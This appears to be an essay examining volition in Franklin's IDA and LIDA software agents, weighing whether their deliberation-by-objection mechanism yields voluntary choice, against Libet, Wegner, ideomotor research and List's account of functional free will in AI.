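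The safeguards look less suitable for the employee's decision about copying the program than they did for jobs and drinks. An objection loses activation each time it reaches broadcast, so a strong proposal can outlast a weak objection. But the objection that copying the program is stealing is just as valid the third time it comes up. Deadlines add to the problem, because a codelet that watches for an approaching deadline gains activation as the date gets closer, and each reminder takes more time off the timer. Wallach, Franklin and Allen accept that an agent may have to act before it has dealt with every objection, and point out that people do so too.

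They also expect strongly activated rules to outlast weak proposals and so force the agent to find a better one. This works only if a rule's activation matches its moral importance, which the procedure does not ensure. They acknowledge that a LIDA agent might act on a strongly reinforced impulse without considering other people's needs, and they call the model "morally neutral". They question whether proposers and objectors are too simple to represent conflicts between rules.

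One possible remedy is modeled on IDA's hard constraints. A moral agent could apply its strictest prohibitions before any proposer acts, and the learned rule against copying software already works somewhat like this. The designers would still have to decide which rules to apply this way, because the contest between codelets cannot determine that.

### Which versions have run

*IDA on Will* lists voluntary action selection among the modules of the running program, so IDA apparently ran the original procedure. Franklin gives no separate results for it, such as how often proposers disagreed, how many rounds a choice took, or how often the shrinking wait decided the outcome.

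The LIDA versions have less working software to support them. A table in the 2016 tutorial marks voluntary decision making as not yet implemented, both in the group's general toolkit for building LIDA agents and in the agents themselves. At least one agent partially implements moral decision making, but the entry for voluntary decisions implies that this agent did not run the contest between proposers and objectors. Franklin and colleagues were also developing an agent for medical diagnosis, and this work had only begun to lead them to think about deliberation over many cycles.

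The titles of CCRG's later papers don't mention an implementation either, so IDA is the only program known to have run any version of the procedure. The versions with supporters, separate timers or objections drawn from an agent's life story have apparently never been implemented. To implement them, a programmer would have to specify how a supporter affects a running timer and whether a rival proposal stops the first proposal's timer.

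## In what sense the choice is voluntary

Franklin held that IDA makes a voluntary choice when it picks a job to offer. His papers supply the steps of an argument for this:

1. A choice is voluntary if the agent consciously deliberated on it.
2. Information is conscious, in the functional sense, when the system broadcasts it to all its codelets.
3. IDA broadcasts proposals and any objections before it marks a job as one to offer.
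4. IDA therefore chooses the job voluntarily, in the functional sense.

Someone who thinks that IDA feels nothing can accept step 2, which defines a term, and step 3, which describes how the program works. Step 1 is harder to judge because "consciously" could have two meanings there. If it has the functional meaning, a voluntary choice requires only that the system broadcast the options and objections, and the conclusion follows. If it means that the chooser must experience the options, IDA qualifies only if broadcasting produces experience, which Franklin didn't claim.

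Franklin and colleagues defended the functional meaning of "consciousness" by comparing the word with "memory", which researchers already use for a general cognitive function. They added that psychologists assess conscious cognition in people by methods such as checking what they can report. IDA apparently did not yet report its experiences, since Franklin wrote in *"Conscious" Software Agents* that it "could be made to report" them. IDA therefore counts as conscious because of its mechanism rather than the kind of reports used to assess people. Adding such reports would provide little evidence that IDA is conscious, since a programmer can make a program report almost anything.

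IDA's lack of a self, which Franklin acknowledged, matters too, because people usually think of a choice as belonging to someone. The codelets together select a job, but the program does not represent itself as the one choosing. Franklin could reply that the choice belongs to the whole program, just as a person's choice belongs to the person and not to some group of neurons. The choice would then have an owner, but the owner would not know it was choosing. CCRG lists papers from 2011 to 2023 on a self for LIDA, so the group evidently thought the problem worth addressing.

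Franklin left open whether IDA is sentient, but he and his colleagues later pressed the case for machine consciousness. In a passage quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Franklin quotes* (2009), they ask why, if all mammals are conscious, artificial systems that process information in much the same way should not be. A commenter on that course page objects that the question assumes experience depends on function and not on physical makeup. Eric Schwitzgebel opens *AI and Consciousness* (2026) with the view that experts still do not know whether AI systems can be conscious. The functional claim about IDA's choices can be true either way.

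### The reply to Wegner

Franklin states that *IDA on Will* answers Thomas Clark's review of Wegner's book, not the book itself. According to Clark's summary, people notice that their intentions regularly come before their actions and conclude that the intentions cause the actions. Wegner proposes instead that a hugely complicated set of mechanisms produces both, and that people credit the conscious intention because they cannot observe these mechanisms. Similarly, a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm without causing it, because a change in the atmosphere causes both.

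Franklin replies that in the IDA model the conscious intention helps cause the action. If a proposal is never broadcast, the timekeeper doesn't start waiting and the job isn't marked. The intention is therefore unlike a barometer reading, which indicates a storm but doesn't help cause it.

This is a good reply to the inference that intentions do nothing if unconscious mechanisms produce them all, because the mechanisms may act through the intentions. But Franklin's group designed IDA so that broadcasts would affect its actions, so the program's behavior is no evidence that human intentions affect ours. Franklin also leaves out part of Wegner's subject, the experience of willing, which IDA does not model. Wegner could accept every codelet in IDA as a plausible piece of the hidden machinery and still ask why people feel that they are in control.

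Clark suggests that people cling to the idea of conscious control because they believe in "contra-causal" free will, the power to act from a will that nothing else causes. Franklin rejects this kind of free will as magic. He credits Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, with separating will from free will. On this view, people do make choices, even if prior causes determine which ones. Franklin refers readers to Sloman's short 1992–93 article and his own book *Artificial Minds* (1995) for the argument.

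This puts Franklin close to compatibilism, the view that free will is compatible with determinism, except that he is willing to give up the word "free". *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) reports that almost 60 percent of the philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists. Franklin considers the matter closed, but the survey doesn't show that it is. His claim about IDA, however, requires only that a deterministic system can choose, which many people who deny free will would accept.

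### Libet's experiment

Clark also cites the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt like it and to report when they first became aware of intending to move. Libet recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that comes before such movements. Franklin accepted Libet's measurements but interpreted them differently.

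| Time before movement | Libet's finding | Franklin's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 550 ms | The readiness potential begins | An attention codelet decides to propose the movement |
| 550 to 200 ms | The person is not yet aware of an intention | The codelet gathers information and competes for broadcast |
| About 200 ms | The person becomes aware of the intention | The proposal reaches consciousness |
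| 200 to 0 ms | The person can still veto the movement | The timekeeper waits for objections |

Libet took the start of the readiness potential as the moment of decision, which would make the decision unconscious. For Franklin, only the proposal is unconscious at that point, and the decision comes at the end, when nothing has opposed the proposal. This also explains how Libet's veto could work, since an objection in the last 200 ms before the movement would stop it.

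Franklin admitted a problem with the timing. The first codelet takes about 350 ms to reach consciousness, but the timekeeper has to start up, and any objector has to reach consciousness, within 200 ms. He suggested that the first stage takes longer because the brain must set up a behavior stream for deliberating, which is then ready for the second stage. In his model, however, the broadcast comes before that stream, and he dates a person's conscious experience to the broadcast. The extra time would therefore come after awareness and could not explain the delay before it. He ended by asking, without answering, whether people become conscious of something only once a structure for responding to it is in place.

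The group estimates five to ten cycles a second, so each cycle would last 100 to 200 ms and only one or two would fit in the final 200 ms. That leaves an objector very little time to notice the proposal, form a coalition and win. The longer first interval is easier to explain, because a weak urge to move might lose a few competitions before it won one. If so, the interval should grow when the person has more on their mind, which experimenters could check.

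More basically, Libet's task hardly involves voluntary action as Franklin defines it, because his definition requires deliberation and Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. The experiment may bear on James's rule that an unopposed idea leads to movement, but it reveals little about how people make choices that need deliberation, such as which of two jobs to take.

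Later research has weakened both interpretations. In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that much of the readiness potential reflects random fluctuations in brain activity. When people have only a weak reason to move, they tend to move when a fluctuation carries the activity over a threshold. Averaging many recordings aligned to the movement then produces a slow rise. If this is right, the start of the rise marks neither Libet's decision nor Franklin's proposal. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. They found a readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before choices that determined which charity would receive money. The signal may therefore be missing from the kind of choice that Franklin's model describes.

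*The neural antecedents to voluntary action* (2014) questions the inference from timing itself. The earliest event may be the most important in a simple chain of causes, but the brain runs many processes in parallel, so the importance of each depends on how strongly it affects the action. If people can change an action with full control 200 ms beforehand, a weak bias 1,000 ms beforehand does little to make it less voluntary. This supports Franklin's answer to Clark without relying on IDA. But the paper also maintains that things without sentience can do things, as a stone does when it rolls downhill, but cannot act. By that standard, an IDA that feels nothing performs no actions, voluntary or otherwise. Franklin's functional sense of "voluntary" departs from this account of the ordinary concept, and he would have to defend it as useful to psychology.

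### Objections to calling the choice voluntary

IDA's designers wrote the proposers' preferences, so perhaps they made the choices. The best reply is that nobody selects their own starting preferences. List points out that a judge who holds someone to a contract doesn't require them to have controlled everything that shaped their character. The designers also could not have decided each case in advance, because they did not know which sailors would write or which jobs would be vacant.

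The objection is still fair, because people can examine a preference and try to change it, and Franklin describes nothing like this in IDA's proposers. LIDA should be better able to do this. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, describe an agent whose values are links between what it perceives and positive or negative feelings. Attention can strengthen these links, and a rule becomes open to revision each time it reaches consciousness. After acting, the agent compares the result with what it expected and learns from any difference. Such an agent would acquire values that its designers had not written. It is less clear whether it could decide that one of its own basic goals was bad.

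A different complaint is that the timekeeper marks a job when the wait ends, though nothing in IDA has judged that job to be the best. Franklin could answer that a conscious judgment cannot end every deliberation. If people always had to judge that they had deliberated enough, they would need a further judgment about that one, and so on without end. For James, the absence of opposition was enough to stop the process. This answer is convincing when a proposal survives the full first wait, because objectors have had a reasonable chance to respond. After several rounds, the wait may be too short for a good objection to appear, which makes it harder to see the outcome as the result of deliberation.

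Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that a contest of this kind could be a mere "battle of urges", but they count it as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. IDA's elements do, since low moving costs are a reason any detailer might give. But people who deliberate well also tend to yield to the better reason. In the invented contest between jobs A and B, answering one tick faster was enough to change the winner. IDA can therefore have a reason for each job but no reason for choosing one over the other. People sometimes choose this way too, for example between two similar brands of coffee, but few would consider that a model of deliberation.

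James's effort of attention is the feature of his theory that IDA most clearly lacks. A proposer can bring its job back repeatedly, but it loses activation each time. Franklin and colleagues do allow for voluntary, effortful attention that continues over many cycles in pursuit of a conscious goal. In LIDA, a strong constraint such as the rule against killing can also stay highly active through its links with shame or fear. Neither fully matches James's example of an exhausted sailor, who has to hold on to an idea that is losing to thoughts of sleep. A strong link to fear would make that idea a strong competitor, so the sailor would need less effort to hold on to it. Effortful attention comes closer, but Franklin and colleagues don't explain how the effort affects the contest between proposers and objectors. Franklin's best reply is that effort belongs to hard cases, as James himself thought,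 and most voluntary choices are not hard. That supports calling IDA's choice of job voluntary, but the model still doesn't explain how an agent resists temptation.

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen acknowledge that moral philosophers may object that the agent doesn't really reflect, because it lacks autonomy or will in Kant's sense. For Kant, an autonomous being acts on principles that it gives itself through reason. They reply that it is still useful to set out the many mechanisms that contribute to moral decisions, and they don't try to show that LIDA has Kantian autonomy or will.

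A stronger reply in IDA's defense is that voluntary choice doesn't require Kantian autonomy, since someone who chooses orange juice over beer does so voluntarily without legislating any principle. The objection has more force against treating such an agent as morally responsible. Wallach, Franklin and Allen seem to agree, since they list a sense of self and an understanding of other minds among the probable requirements for full moral agency. IDA has no self, so it would fall short by their standard as well as Kant's.

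### What experiments on ideomotor theory support

Psychologists have tested ideomotor theory extensively since the 1990s, mostly by studying how expecting a movement's effects helps to produce the movement. In a standard experiment by Birgit Elsner and Bernhard Hommel (2001), people first learn that each of two keys produces its own tone. The tones then signal which key to press. People find it harder to respond to a tone by pressing the key that did not produce it earlier. Hearing the tone apparently prepares the movement that used to cause it.

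*Modern Ideomotor Theory of Goal-Directed Action is not What You Think* (Hommel and Eder, 2024) defends this interpretation against the psychologist Ruud Custers. Custers accepts that the theory may explain how people produce movements of their own bodies, but he thinks they rely on beliefs about cause and effect to produce effects in the outside world. Hommel and Eder answer that believing that a key produces a tone gives nobody a reason to press the key on hearing the tone. They also report that the effect persists during a demanding second task, and that it occurs in infants and even with actions that lead to an electric shock. They are defending a method that Hommel helped to devise, but these findings are hard to explain as deliberate use of a belief.

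The findings favour James's view that the idea of an effect tends to produce the movement, but they give less support to Baars and Franklin, who give consciousness a central role. Hommel and Eder cite experiments in which effects shown too briefly for people to notice still primed the matching action. *Effect Anticipation and the Experience of Voluntary Action Control* (Bremer, 2017) reviews the evidence and likewise concludes that expected effects influence willed actions whether or not people are conscious of them. Baars could reply that pressing a practised key is routine, and so is not one of the choices that *Why volition is a foundation issue for psychology* says require conscious access.

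None of this directly tests IDA's rule for accepting proposals. Hommel and Eder describe ideomotor theory as an account of how people turn a selected action into a movement, whereas IDA's timekeeper is part of the selection. For selection, they cite Hommel's GOALIATH, in which stored actions compete according to how well they match several criteria, such as speed and safety when reaching for a cup of coffee. That is closer to IDA's fitness score than to its rule of accepting a proposal if nothing opposes it in time.

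The closest evidence for the rule may be the finding, which Franklin and colleagues cite from research on decision making, that people tend to prefer the first candidate solution that comes to mind. The rule would produce this pattern when nothing opposes the first proposal, but so would simply stopping at the first acceptable option, with no timer or objectors. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by controlling when an objection comes to mind and checking whether the same objection prevents the choice only if it comes early enough.

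### Functional free will in newer AI agents

Recent philosophers have made a related claim about AI while setting consciousness aside. List, who does not discuss IDA, argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent that acts on something like beliefs and goals, has alternatives to choose from, and has beliefs and goals that make the difference to what it does. A system meets these conditions if explaining its behavior in these terms works better than explaining it as a mechanism. Thermostats and simple chess computers do not meet them. Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, builds on List and argues that agents combining a large language model with memory, planning and the means to act have free will in this functional sense. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls List's conditions necessary but not sufficient.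 It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and that this ability requires felt experience.

IDA is a doubtful case by List's standard, for reasons unrelated to whether it feels anything. Its designers could explain a choice by listing the proposers' weights and the waiting times, much as a programmer could explain a chess computer's move. List's third condition also requires that the same goal lead to the same action in similar circumstances. When a small change in a codelet's speed reverses the result, the proposers' preferences alone do not explain which job won. A choice can therefore be voluntary by Franklin's standard but involve too little control to meet List's. An agent with no global workspace could meet List's standard but would fail Franklin's.
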